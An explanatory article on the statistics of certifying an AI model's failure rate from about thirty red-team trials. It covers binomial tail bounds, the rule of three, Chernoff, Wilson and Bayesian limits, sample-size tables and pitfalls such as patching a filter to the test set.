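# Certifying an AI model's failure rate from about thirty red-team cases: held-out test bounds and PAC-Bayes bounds

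## What a failure-rate certificate claims

A failure-rate certificate is an upper limit on how often an AI model fails, computed from a set of tests. The procedure that computes it has at most a stated probability of giving a limit below the true failure rate. The statistics behind it are old. If no patient in a drug trial suffers a given side effect, the side effect may still occur at a low rate, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained how to calculate an upper limit on that rate from the number of patients alone. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to red-teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a model to find out what harm it will do.

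A developer has a model almost ready for release. Its development data includes old prompts, logged failures, and the cases the team used to tune the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) and set the output filter. The team also has thirty red-team trials that nobody has yet run on the finished model. It runs them, and the model fails zero, one or two. The developer now needs to know what upper limit on the failure rate it can publish.

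### Why only thirty

The trials that matter most for safety tend to need either an expert's judgement or a long run by an AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools. An audit may therefore have only about thirty cases, even though public sets of attack prompts run to hundreds of items. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) names the cost and time of annotation as a major bottleneck and puts the usual number of cases at 10 to 50. For agent runs, *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) prices one pass through PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate twenty machine-learning papers, at about $9,500. It prices a single-run sweep of nine models over nine agent benchmarks at $40,000, and the same sweep with eight repeats at roughly $320,000.

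Some tests are cheap to run but take months to build. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for models to break into. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra attempted it 12 times, and that its median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Thirty such runs would cost about $5,000, a small sum for a large developer. Building thirty different networks of that quality, at five months each, would take one team more than twelve years.

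Practitioners recommend similar numbers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *Q: How many examples do I need for an eval?*, now recommend 100 recorded sessions for a first review, with at least the first 30 annotated by hand. This advice is not about certification, though. Anthropic defends small samples because early changes to a system have large effects, which a few cases can show. A certificate must instead bound the rate of failures that may be rare enough for thirty cases to contain none. Tasks collected because a model once failed them are also not a random sample of what users or attackers will send.

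### Trials, failures and the failure rate

A trial is one scored attempt to make the model fail, and n is the number of trials behind a bound. There are often several ways to count the trials in a test session. Anthropic distinguishes a task, which is one test with defined inputs and success criteria, from a trial, which is one attempt at that task. The 12 runs on Zero Energy are 12 trials of a single task. They measure how reliably the model breaks into that network but give no statistical guarantee about the next one. Thirty attempts at one task and one attempt at each of thirty tasks both give n = 30, but the failure rates they measure can differ greatly.

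Kaur illustrates this problem with the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. The card reports that on four of 328 prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Testers sampled and scored five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of harmful ones. A reader can therefore compute a rate per prompt (about 1.2%) but not per response, which is the unit users receive. Conversation-length attacks raise the same issue. An expert who sends a hundred messages, shaping each by the reply to the last, has run one trial by Kaur's count, because a second trial requires a fresh start with no shared state.

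A failure is the event the developer counts, and k is the number of failures observed. Before seeing the results, someone has to write the rule that scores each transcript as "failure" or "no failure". This rule determines what the rate means. A stricter rule that also counts borderline answers as failures gives a higher failure rate for the same model. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) studies models that screen prompts for attacks. It counts a missed attack as a failure and bases its risk bound on malicious prompts only, so the resulting figure is a share of attacks, not of all traffic.

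In dangerous-capability trials, a "failure" means that the model succeeds at a task nobody wants it to be able to do, such as breaking into a hardened network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the range in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore has k = 12 failures in n = 12 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol has k = 0. On an earlier, easier range, AISI saw Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview complete the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. These counts depend on a scoring rule for runs that crash or time out.

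This reversal makes broken tasks dangerous. Anthropic warns that when a frontier model never passes a task over many trials, the task is usually broken. A broken task makes a model look worse than it is on a coding benchmark, but on a dangerous-capability test it makes the model look safe. The developer then gets a clean record and a low failure-rate bound from tasks that no model could have completed. Developers can guard against this by checking that a reference solution passes the grader, or that a model already known to have the capability can complete the task.

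The failure rate, p, is the probability that a new trial from the stated distribution ends in failure. The team cannot observe p directly, so it estimates p as k/n after observing k failures in n trials. The failure rate depends on more than the model. Kaur lists the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol as things that change p while the model stays the same. The configuration under test also matters, meaning the particular checkpoint, system prompt and filter settings. For example, AISI ran its cyber trials with the models' safeguards disabled, and says the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on.

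### One certificate, written out

Suppose all thirty trials come back clean. A complete certificate might then read:

> The developer ran release candidate 4, including the system prompt and output filter that will ship with it, once on each of thirty attack requests drawn independently from the red team's scenario generator. Two experts, using a rubric fixed beforehand, judged none of the thirty answers harmful. With 95% confidence, the probability that this system gives a harmful answer to a new request from the same generator is at most 9.5%.

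The generator supplies the distribution, the rubric is the scoring rule, 9.5% is the bound and 95% is the confidence. The number is meaningless unless all four are given. "Our model fails less than 10% of the time" could refer to ordinary users, amateur attackers or a professional red team, and the three rates may differ by orders of magnitude. Published safety documents tend to be less detailed than the example. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that gave an exact numerator and denominator for a harm rate.

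The bound is easy to check when there are no failures. A system with a failure rate of 9.5% gets through thirty independent trials without a failure about 5% of the time (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05), and a system with a higher failure rate does so less often. Zero failures in thirty trials therefore gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. This is a modest result, since it is compatible with a model that never fails and also with one that fails on one attack in eleven.

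### What 95% confidence means

The remaining 5% is the procedure's error probability, δ. An upper bound is valid at level δ if, whatever the true failure rate, the procedure yields a number below it with probability at most δ.

Suppose a model's true failure rate is 10%. It produces no failures in about 4.2% of batches of thirty trials. The developer then announces "at most 9.5%", which is false. In every other batch there is at least one failure, so the bound is roughly 15% or higher and the announcement is true. The procedure is therefore wrong about 4.2% of the time on this model, within the 5% it allows. It is never wrong on a model with a true rate of 5%, because 9.5% is the lowest bound that thirty trials can give.

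The certificate does not make it 95% probable that the model is safe, or even that its failure rate is below 9.5%. If a developer's models all fail 20% of the time, about one in eight hundred will still pass all thirty trials and receive a false certificate of "at most 9.5%". The procedure also gives a bound below 20% after one or two failures, so in total it errs on about 4.4% of this developer's models, which is within the 5% allowed. Yet every certificate this developer gets from a clean run is false, whereas every one would be true for a developer whose models all fail once in a thousand attempts. Calculating a probability for this particular model therefore also requires an assumption about how good such models were likely to be before the test, and the certificate is designed not to use one.

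*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, makes the same point about a zero-event bound on false alerts and adds that the bound does not predict that further audits will be clean. A model with a 5% failure rate passes thirty trials without a failure about one time in five. Its next thirty trials will most likely contain a failure, which would not contradict the certificate.

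All these figures depend on the trials being independent and identically distributed. Each case must come from the same stated distribution, and the outcome of one must not change the chance of failure in another. Thirty rewordings of a single jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals) badly violate this assumption, because the model will probably resist all of them or fail on most, and the developer learns little more than from one trial. Cases that share an author can violate it in a similar way. A red team can also violate it by choosing each attack based on the last result or by stopping when the record looks good, and such testing needs a different kind of bound. Even independent trials may come from a test distribution that doesn't resemble the attacks the model will face after release.

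### Development data and certifying trials

Development data are the cases a team uses to build, tune or choose the model before seeing the certifying trials. Whether a case is development data or certifying data depends only on how the team uses it. If a team uses a file of thirty attacks to certify a model, then reads the results and changes the system in response, that file becomes development data.

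Suppose the model fails six of the thirty trials. An engineer adds a filter rule that catches the wording of those six requests, then runs all thirty again. Now k = 0, and the formula gives a bound of 9.5%. But new attacks from the same generator are worded differently, so the rule catches hardly any of them, and the model still fails about one in five. A fix that also worked on new attacks could have produced the same second run, so we can't tell from that run whether the model's failure rate has fallen.

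Even if no one patches anything, the bound can fail when a team picks the best of several test records, because the formula is meant for a single record. Suppose a team compares twenty configurations on the same thirty trials and ships one with no failures. If all twenty have a true failure rate of 10%, each has a 4.2% chance of a clean record. If they fail on unrelated cases, there is a 58% chance that at least one comes out clean and the team issues a false 95% certificate. Configurations of one model usually fail on overlapping cases, which lowers that chance but does not restore the guarantee.

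The usual remedy is to split the data. Husain and Shankar advise reserving 40 to 45% of the labelled examples for one final test when checking an automated judge. That is practical with the hundred or more examples they have in mind, but harder with only thirty cases, because the team cannot use the cases set aside for certification to improve or choose the model.

### Two routes to a bound

*How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of getting a valid bound from a small dataset. Its leading example has thirty datapoints, almost exactly the scale considered here.

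For a test-set bound, the developer chooses a configuration using only development data, freezes it, runs the thirty trials and computes an upper limit on the failure rate from the number of failures. If the trials show that a different filter setting would have done better, the developer may switch to it, but the certificate does not cover the new setting.

The other is a PAC-Bayes bound, a result from learning theory ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). Before seeing the trials, the developer distributes weight across the possible configurations, and may use development data to do so. The developer may then shift weight towards the configurations that did well in the trials. The bound holds for all such shifts at once, so it remains valid when the developer chooses one after seeing the results, but it gets looser the further the weight moves. It limits the failure rate of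 a system that picks its configuration at random according to the final weights, which is an average over configurations.

Held-out test bounds and PAC-Bayes bounds differ in whether the developer may use the thirty cases to help choose what to deploy, and in how much looser the bound becomes if so. PAC-Bayes bounds allow this, and developers want that freedom. The guardrail paper, for instance, also uses the data set aside for certification to select among candidate prompts.

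## Upper bounds from held-out trials

If the developer freezes the configuration first and then draws the cases independently, thirty trials behave like thirty tosses of a coin that comes up "failure" with probability p. Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) derives the standard test-set bounds by treating errors this way. The tutorial is about classifiers, but the mathematics uses only the number of errors, so it applies equally to a language model that gives some harmful answers. Langford points out that nobody can verify the bounds' assumption that cases are independent and identically distributed.

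### The binomial tail bound

Under that assumption the number of failures, K, has a binomial distribution, and the probability of seeing k or fewer failures is

> P(K ≤ k) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n trials fail. This probability shrinks as p grows, because a worse model is less likely to produce a good record. The binomial tail bound is the largest p at which it is still at least δ. Any higher failure rate would make a record this good an event of less than 5% probability.

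With no failures, the sum has a single term, (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it equal to δ gives p = 1 − δ^(1/n). For thirty trials, this is the 9.5% bound in the sample certificate.

With one failure in 30 trials, the probability of seeing at most one failure is (1 − p)³⁰ + 30p(1 − p)²⁹. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. No simple formula gives that value, so it has to be found by trying different values of p. The probability is 18.4% at p = 10%, 1.1% at p = 20% and 4.8% at p = 15%. Narrowing the search further gives an upper bound of about 14.9%.

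That this procedure errs at most 5% of the time can be proved as follows. Suppose the true failure rate is p. A count is "low" if, at that p, the chance of a count no higher is below δ, here 5%. The bound drops below p only when the observed count is low, meaning no higher than the highest low count. By the definition of "low", the chance of that is below δ. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a paper on automated judges with guaranteed error limits, uses essentially this argument.

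No other rule can give a tighter upper bound from pass-or-fail trials at the same confidence level, provided that its bound never falls as the number of failures rises. Suppose a rule gave a bound of 9% after thirty trials without a failure. A model with a failure rate of 9.2% passes all thirty about 5.5% of the time, so the bound would be false more often than the 5% allowed at 95% confidence. The same argument applies to any number of failures. Langford calls the held-out bound "essentially, perfectly tight".

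The actual error probability is often below 5%, though, because failures come in whole numbers. If the true failure rate is between 9.5% and 14.9%, the bound is false only when a run has no failures. The chance of such a run falls from 5% at the lower end of the range to 0.8% at the upper end. Just past 14.9%, a single failure also gives a false bound, and the error probability jumps back to 5%. Statisticians therefore call the method conservative.

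### Computing it with software

Most code computes the bound as the 95% quantile of a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution, which in a spreadsheet is BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k). *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* uses this formula.

*RubricWorld* (2026), which applies the bound to edits of an automated grader's rubric, warns that the Beta quantile is only a way of computing the bound and does not represent a prior. The formula can look Bayesian because Beta distributions are also the usual priors for a failure rate. To see how the Beta distribution arises without a prior, suppose each trial gets an independent, uniform random number between 0 and 1 and fails if that number is below p. Then more than k trials fail exactly when the (k + 1)-th smallest number is below p, and the (k + 1)-th smallest of n such numbers has a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution.

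Statistical packages usually return a two-sided interval, which at 95% confidence allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. After no failures in thirty trials, the "exact 95%" interval has an upper end of 11.6%. That is a valid upper bound, but its confidence is 97.5%. A developer who wants an upper limit at 95% needs the one-sided version.

The lower limit is used to show that the model fails at least a certain fraction of the time. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) finds it of little use for rare harms, because it is zero unless the sample contains a harmful output, and finding one can take an enormous number of samples.

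### The rule of three

The zero-failure bound has a well-known shortcut. Since 1 − p is never more than e⁻ᵖ, the chance of a clean run is at most e⁻ⁿᵖ. Setting this equal to δ gives

> p ≤ log(1/δ) / n,

where log is the natural logarithm. For δ = 0.05 the numerator is 2.996, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Thirty clean trials give 10%, slightly above the exact 9.5%, so the approximation errs on the safe side. It also improves as n grows. For AdvBench, a set of 520 attack prompts that Kaur uses as an example, a clean run gives 0.58% by the rule of three and 0.57% exactly.

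The 3 in the rule of three is for 95% confidence. At 99% confidence it becomes 4.6, and thirty trials without a failure then give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 14% by the exact formula, or 15% by the shortcut. The rule applies only when no trial fails.

### The Chernoff bound

The Chernoff bound replaces the binomial sum with a single exponential. The derivation that Langford gives starts by weighting each possible outcome by e^(−λK), where λ is any positive number. This weight is large when there are few failures. Having k or fewer failures is the same event as having e^(−λK) ≥ e^(−λk), and Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity exceeds a threshold with probability at most its average divided by that threshold. So

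> P(K ≤ k) ≤ e^(λk) · E[e^(−λK)] = e^(λk) · (1 − p + p e^(−λ))ⁿ.

The last step uses independence, since the average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages.

This holds for every positive λ, so one picks the value that makes the right-hand side smallest. Write q = k/n for the observed failure rate, and suppose it is below p. Setting the derivative to zero gives e^λ = p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)), and substituting this back leaves

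> P(K ≤ k) ≤ e^(−n·kl(q, p)), where kl(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The binary divergence kl(q, p) is zero when the observed rate q equals the true rate p, and it grows as they separate. An observed failure rate far below the true one therefore becomes exponentially unlikely as trials accumulate. The Chernoff bound is the largest p for which exp(−n kl(k/n, p)) is at least δ, or equivalently, for which kl(k/n, p) ≤ log(1/δ)/n. Because the exponential is never smaller than the binomial probability of k or fewer failures, the Chernoff bound is never lower than the binomial tail bound.

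Inverting kl gives the numerical upper bound. For a fixed q, kl(q, p) rises from 0 at p = q towards infinity as p approaches 1, so it equals the target at exactly one p in that range, and repeatedly halving the interval finds that p. With thirty trials the target is 2.996/30 = 0.0999. After one failure, q = 1/30. The divergence is 0.032 at p = 10% and 0.123 at p = 20%, so the upper bound lies between them. The divergence is 0.074 at 15% and 0.098 at 17.5%, and it reaches the target at 17.7%.

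Many textbooks give a still simpler bound that needs no search. Since kl(q, p) is at least 2(p − q)², the failure rate is at most k/n + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)). The table gives all three bounds for thirty trials at 95% confidence.

| Failures in 30 | Binomial tail | Chernoff | Square-root version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 22.3% |
| 1 | 14.9% | 17.7% | 25.7% |
| 2 | 19.5% | 23.3% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 23.9% | 28.2% | 32.3% |

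With no failures, the exact and Chernoff bounds are equal, because kl(0, p) is −log(1 − p) and the Chernoff condition becomes (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ δ. The best λ in the derivation is then infinite, so the weight e^(−λK) becomes 1 for a run with no failures and 0 for any other run, and Markov's inequality holds with equality. After one failure, the Chernoff bound is 2.8 percentage points higher than the exact bound, because the weights overcount runs with no failures and also give some weight to runs with two or more. A developer using Chernoff would need 37 trials with one failure to claim the 14.9% that the exact bound gives from thirty.

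The square-root version is a poor choice for low failure rates. Its margin is the same whether the model failed none of the trials or half of them, even though failure counts vary much less between batches when failures are rare. The margin also shrinks only as 1/√n, whereas the exact zero-failure bound shrinks roughly as 1/n.

There is no reason to publish a Chernoff bound for pass-or-fail trials, since the exact bound takes a single line of code. The Chernoff bound becomes useful when the scores are not pass-or-fail. Suppose experts grade each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 1, and the thirty grades are all zero except for two of 0.5. The total is 1, but K is no longer a binomial count, so the derivation of the exact bound does not apply. Foong, Bruinsma and Burt (2022), in *A Note on the Chernoff Bound for Random Variables*, prove that the Chernoff bound still holds. Because e^(−λx) is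 convex, it lies on or below the straight line joining its values at 0 and 1. The average of e^(−λx) is therefore no larger for graded scores than for pass-or-fail scores with the same mean, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The developer can state with 95% confidence that the model's true average harm grade is at most 0.177, though this does not measure how often the model gives a seriously harmful answer.

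The same note explains why some published formulas have log(2/δ) and others have log(1/δ). Formulas with log(2/δ) limit the error in both directions at once. An upper bound needs only log(1/δ), and using log(2/δ) by mistake raises the zero-failure bound from 9.5% to 11.6%.

The Chernoff bound is also much easier to manipulate than the exact bound, because it is a formula in kl rather than a sum of binomial terms. The main PAC-Bayes bounds have the same form, which is why Foong and colleagues include the Chernoff bound in their comparison alongside the exact one.

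### Why the normal approximation fails

Most AI evaluations that report error bars base them on the central limit theorem rather than on either of these bounds. By that theorem, the average of many independent results is roughly normally distributed. The resulting interval, often called the Wald interval, is the observed rate q plus or minus a multiple of √(q(1 − q)/n).

If the model never failed in the trials, q and the square root are both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. This would wrongly rule out any chance of failure, whether there were thirty trials or only three. Resampling methods such as the bootstrap, which draw new datasets from the observed one, have the same defect because resamples of clean trials never contain a failure.

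The normal-approximation formula is still too low after one failure. Its one-sided 95% upper bound for one failure in thirty is 8.7%, below the exact bound of 9.5% for no failures. After no failures, the formula gives an upper bound of zero, which is false for any model that sometimes fails. This error is more common for models with low failure rates, which are the ones developers most want to certify. A model with a true failure rate of 5% passes all thirty cases in 21% of batches, and one with a true rate of 1% does so in 74%.

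Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured the problem by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, generated 200 datasets each of 3, 10, 30 and 100 trials. They repeated the simulation five times with new random seeds. For every dataset, they computed intervals by several methods at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%. They then measured each method's coverage, the share of its intervals that contained the true rate, which should be 95% for 95% intervals.

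On small datasets, the normal and bootstrap intervals fell well short of their nominal coverage. Even with 100 trials, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Much of the shortfall comes from datasets in which every trial passes or every trial fails, because the interval then has zero width and misses the true rate. When true rates are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, every failure count from 0 to n is equally likely, so 2 in 101 datasets of 100 trials are all-pass or all-fail. These account for about 2 of the missing 2.5 percentage points. With thirty trials the share is 2 in 31, or 6.5%, so coverage could not reach 95% even if every other interval contained the true rate.

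A uniform spread of true rates also makes the normal interval look more reliable than it is in practice, since real systems often have rates at or near 0% or 100%. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) calibrated a similar simulation to agents that operate a computer. About 68% of its test configurations had no successes, and the other 32% or so had only successes. With three runs per configuration, the usual number in that field, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate 25% of the time.

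In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, Anglin (2026) simulated samples of 10 to 250 and found that the Wald (normal) interval and the basic bootstrap were the least accurate of the methods compared. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found bootstrap intervals overconfident in nearly every simulation and advises against them below 100 trials.

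### Intervals that are right on average

Bowyer and colleagues consider the Clopper-Pearson interval, the two-sided form of the binomial tail bound, too wide in practice and prefer two alternatives. One is the Wilson interval, which also starts from a normal approximation but computes the spread from each candidate failure rate instead of the observed one, so its width does not shrink to zero when no failures are observed. Arawjo also recommends it for pass-or-fail results.

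The other is a Bayesian credible interval. The analyst starts with a prior distribution for the failure rate, here the uniform distribution, or Beta(1, 1). After k failures in n trials, Bayes' rule updates this prior to Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and any range containing 95% of that distribution is a 95% credible interval. Both alternatives can also give one-sided upper limits, and for thirty trials they compare as follows.

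| Failures in 30 | Binomial tail | Normal | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 0% | 8.3% | 9.2% |
| 1 | 14.9% | 8.7% | 13.6% | 14.4% |
| 2 | 19.5% | 14.2% | 18.3% | 18.9% |
| 3 | 23.9% | 19.0% | 22.6% | 23.2% |

The Bayesian column is exactly what the binomial tail bound would give if the developer had run a thirty-first trial and the model had passed it, so the uniform prior makes little difference here.

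Neither the Wilson limit nor the Bayesian limit is a certificate, however. A model with a failure rate just above 8.3% has a clean run 7.5% of the time, and each time the Wilson limit is false. The corresponding figure for the Bayesian limit is 5.5%. These small excesses over 5% hardly matter for comparing models or drawing error bars, but a certificate must be false at most 5% of the time, whatever the true failure rate. Meeting that requirement takes the extra width that Bowyer and colleagues object to.

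Bowyer and colleagues' main simulation could not have revealed the difference, because it drew the true rates from the uniform distribution and scored each method on its average coverage. A Bayesian interval with a uniform prior has the right average coverage in that setting by construction. They also tested other distributions of true rates, where the Bayesian intervals tended to be too wide on small samples, and fixed success rates of 50%, 80% and 95%, where the results were much the same as before. These fixed rates all imply a failure rate of at least 5%, and a developer seeking a certificate hopes for a lower one.

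### What a credible bound promises

Unlike a certificate, a Bayesian bound gives a probability that this particular model's failure rate is below the limit, which is a more natural thing to want to know. But that probability is only as reliable as the prior, and with thirty trials the prior can easily outweigh the data.

Suppose a developer believes, from experience with earlier releases, that its models fail about 1% of the time, and expresses this as a Beta(1, 99) prior. Before any trial, the 95% credible limit is already 3.0%. Thirty trials without a failure lower it to 2.3%. The prior accounts for nearly all of the difference between the published 2.3% and the certificate's 9.5%, which is about four times as high.

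Suppose that this release is worse than its predecessors and fails 5% of the time. With that prior, the credible limit stays below 5% unless the model fails at least three of the thirty trials. It would fail fewer than three in about 81% of batches, and the developer would publish a false limit each time. The calculation is correct given the prior, which assigns a probability of only 0.6% to a failure rate of 5% or more. An outside auditor who doubts that prior has no reason to accept the 2.3% limit, but can accept the 9.5% limit, which doesn't depend on a prior.

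## How many trials a claim needs

A developer can also use the binomial tail bound before testing, to work out how many trials a claim will take. Suppose it wants to announce, with 95% confidence, that its model fails at most 5% of the time. A model that fails exactly 5% of the time gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability 0.95ⁿ. The test is long enough once that probability is 5% or less, which happens at 59 trials. For any claimed limit p, the number of failure-free trials required is

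> n = log δ / log(1 − p), rounded up to a whole number.

To allow one or two failures, the developer replaces 0.95ⁿ with the binomial probability of that many failures or fewer, and again finds the smallest n that makes it at most 5%.

| Claimed limit | No failures | One allowed | Two allowed | No failures, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 90 |
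| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 4,603 |

Lowering the claimed limit on the failure rate tenfold takes about ten times as many trials, but raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more. Accepting less confidence therefore saves few trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies control policies for simulated robots, uses 90% confidence. At that level, a claim that the failure rate is below 5% still takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three.

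Nuclear engineers use the same numbers. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, list 59, 93 and 124 as the numbers of simulation runs that bound the 95th percentile of a reactor calculation with 95% confidence. The largest of 59 outputs falls below that percentile only if all 59 do, which has probability 0.95⁵⁹. Pérot, Le Cocguen and colleagues (2019), in *Sampling strategy and statistical analysis for radioactive waste characterization*, had a problem much like a red team's, because they needed a limit on the hydrogen that 2,714 waste drums give off and measuring one drum took over a month. They settled for 90% confidence that at least 90% of the drums were within the limit. Allowing one measured drum to exceed it, this required measuring 38 drums.

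The formula also shows when a test has too few trials to establish a given claim. *RubricWorld* marks a claim "unsupported" if even a record with no failures could not establish it. At 95% confidence, a 5% claim is unsupported with thirty trials, because thirty clean trials support it with only 78% confidence, as the sample sizes that Pérot and colleagues list also show. Making several claims at once requires more trials. A developer who wants 95% confidence that four separate 5% claims are all true can allow each an error probability of 1.25%, and each then needs 86 clean trials instead of 59.

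### Good models that fail the test

A zero-failure test often fails good models, because the error probability δ only limits how often bad models pass. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of what a 1% claim allows, passes the 299-trial test only 74% of the time. A model with a rate of 0.5% also meets the claim but passes only 22% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a model needs a true rate of about 0.017%, nearly sixty times lower than the claim.

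Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, tested a system that uses a small language model to read long logs. Each trial was a log of about 43,700 events, and misreading any one of them counted as a failure. The target was a failure rate of at most 1%. The system passed all 299 trials, which gives an upper bound of 0.997% on the failure rate. On a new machine with fresh logs, the same system failed one trial in 299, and the bound rose to 1.58%. Lee then planned a separate test of 473 trials, enough to meet the target with one failure. One trial failed, which gives a bound of 0.999%.

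But retesting after a miss gives a bad system another chance to pass. A system with a true rate of exactly 1% would pass at least one of the last two tests nearly 10% of the time. Lee reports every run, so a reader can allow for this, but a developer who published only the final test would overstate its confidence. Lee's last test took 54 minutes and cost 63 cents, and few red teams can repeat a test that cheaply.

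### Choosing the trials and the allowed failures together

Factories have long balanced these two errors when deciding whether to accept a batch of goods. They call the chance of accepting a bad batch the consumer's risk, and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives two equations for the number of trials n and the number of allowed failures c. One sets the probability of c or fewer failures when the true failure rate is acceptable, and the other sets it when the rate is unacceptable. The equations have no simple formula as a solution, but a search can find n and c.

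Suppose a developer wants to make a 5% claim, believes its model fails about 1% of the time, and wants at least a 90% chance of passing if that belief is right. For each c, the developer finds the smallest n that supports the claim, then computes how often a model with a 1% failure rate would pass.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a 1% model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
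| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% |

The developer should plan 153 trials and allow three failures. Hallee and Metzroth also recommend 153 runs for their own safety calculations. In their tests on a normal distribution, estimates of the 95th percentile were on average 41% too high with 59 runs and 21% too high with 153.

A test plan that allows some failures may be too lenient for a certificate. NIST's example plan allows three defects in 52 items. It accepts 98% of batches in which 2% of items are defective, but also 22% of batches in which 10% are defective. Passing it therefore would not support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the defect rate is below 10%.

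With thirty trials, a developer whose model fails 1% of the time has a 96% chance of seeing at most one failure, which lets it claim a failure rate of at most 15%. With no failures, it can claim at most 9.5%. It doesn't have to choose between these claims beforehand, because the binomial tail bound is valid for any number of failures, but it does have to fix the number of trials. If a developer runs 299 trials and extends the test to 473 only if it sees one failure, a model with a 1% failure rate gets its certificate 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

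### Kaur's evidential ceiling

Kaur asks how far a test result should change anyone's mind. The paper defines an evaluation's evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result, within a fixed testing budget, can shift the odds between "elevated risk" and "acceptable risk". There is a separate ceiling for each direction. For a fixed set of prompts, the best evidence of safety is a run with no failures. If p₁ is the elevated failure rate and p₀ the acceptable one, such a run multiplies the odds of elevated risk by

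> Λ₀ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ.

If a model passes all 520 AdvBench prompts, the multiplier for a failure rate of 0.1% against one of 0.05% is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 44%. Relabelling or averaging the same results does not provide more evidence.

The formula can also be solved for the number of clean trials needed to shift the odds by a given amount. If the acceptable failure rate is half the elevated rate, cutting the odds tenfold takes 458 clean trials at an elevated rate of 1% and 46,049 at 0.01%. Kaur derives the required shift from how bad each of the two mistakes would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay needs a hundredfold shift, which takes 915 clean trials at 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. With a budget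 of 100,000 trials, even halving the odds is impossible for elevated rates below about 0.0014%. Kaur argues that for harms that rare, developers should stop building larger benchmarks and find other kinds of evidence.

Kaur then audits eight public test suites of 250 to 2,100 prompts, computing for each the "false-certification" probability, which is the chance that a model with a given failure rate produces no failures. At a failure rate of 0.1%, this probability is 73.1% for StrongREJECT (313 prompts), 59.4% for AdvBench and 12.2% for the largest suite. At 1%, it is only 0.5% for AdvBench, and seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed to keep it below 5%. Comparing two models takes more prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, a developer needs about 3,679 prompts per model, far more than any of the suites has.

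Kaur calculated these figures from prompt counts and assumed failure rates, without running any models. Some of the suites don't test for harmful answers. One measures how often a model refuses safe requests, and another is a multiple-choice quiz. The term "false certification" can also mislead. A clean AdvBench run supports the claim that a model fails at most 0.57% of the time, which is true of a model that fails 0.1% of the time. The 59.4% is an error rate only if a developer takes the clean run as proof of a failure rate below 0.1%.

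### One failure against a clean record

According to the paper, a clean record can be stronger evidence than a failure. One failure in n trials multiplies the odds of elevated risk by (p₁/p₀) × [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ⁻¹, where p₁ is the elevated failure rate and p₀ is the acceptable one. With 520 trials and p₀ set to half of p₁, a clean record and a single failure carry equal weight when p₁ is 0.133%, and the clean record carries more only when p₁ is higher. At a p₁ of 1%, Kaur finds that the clean record carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure.

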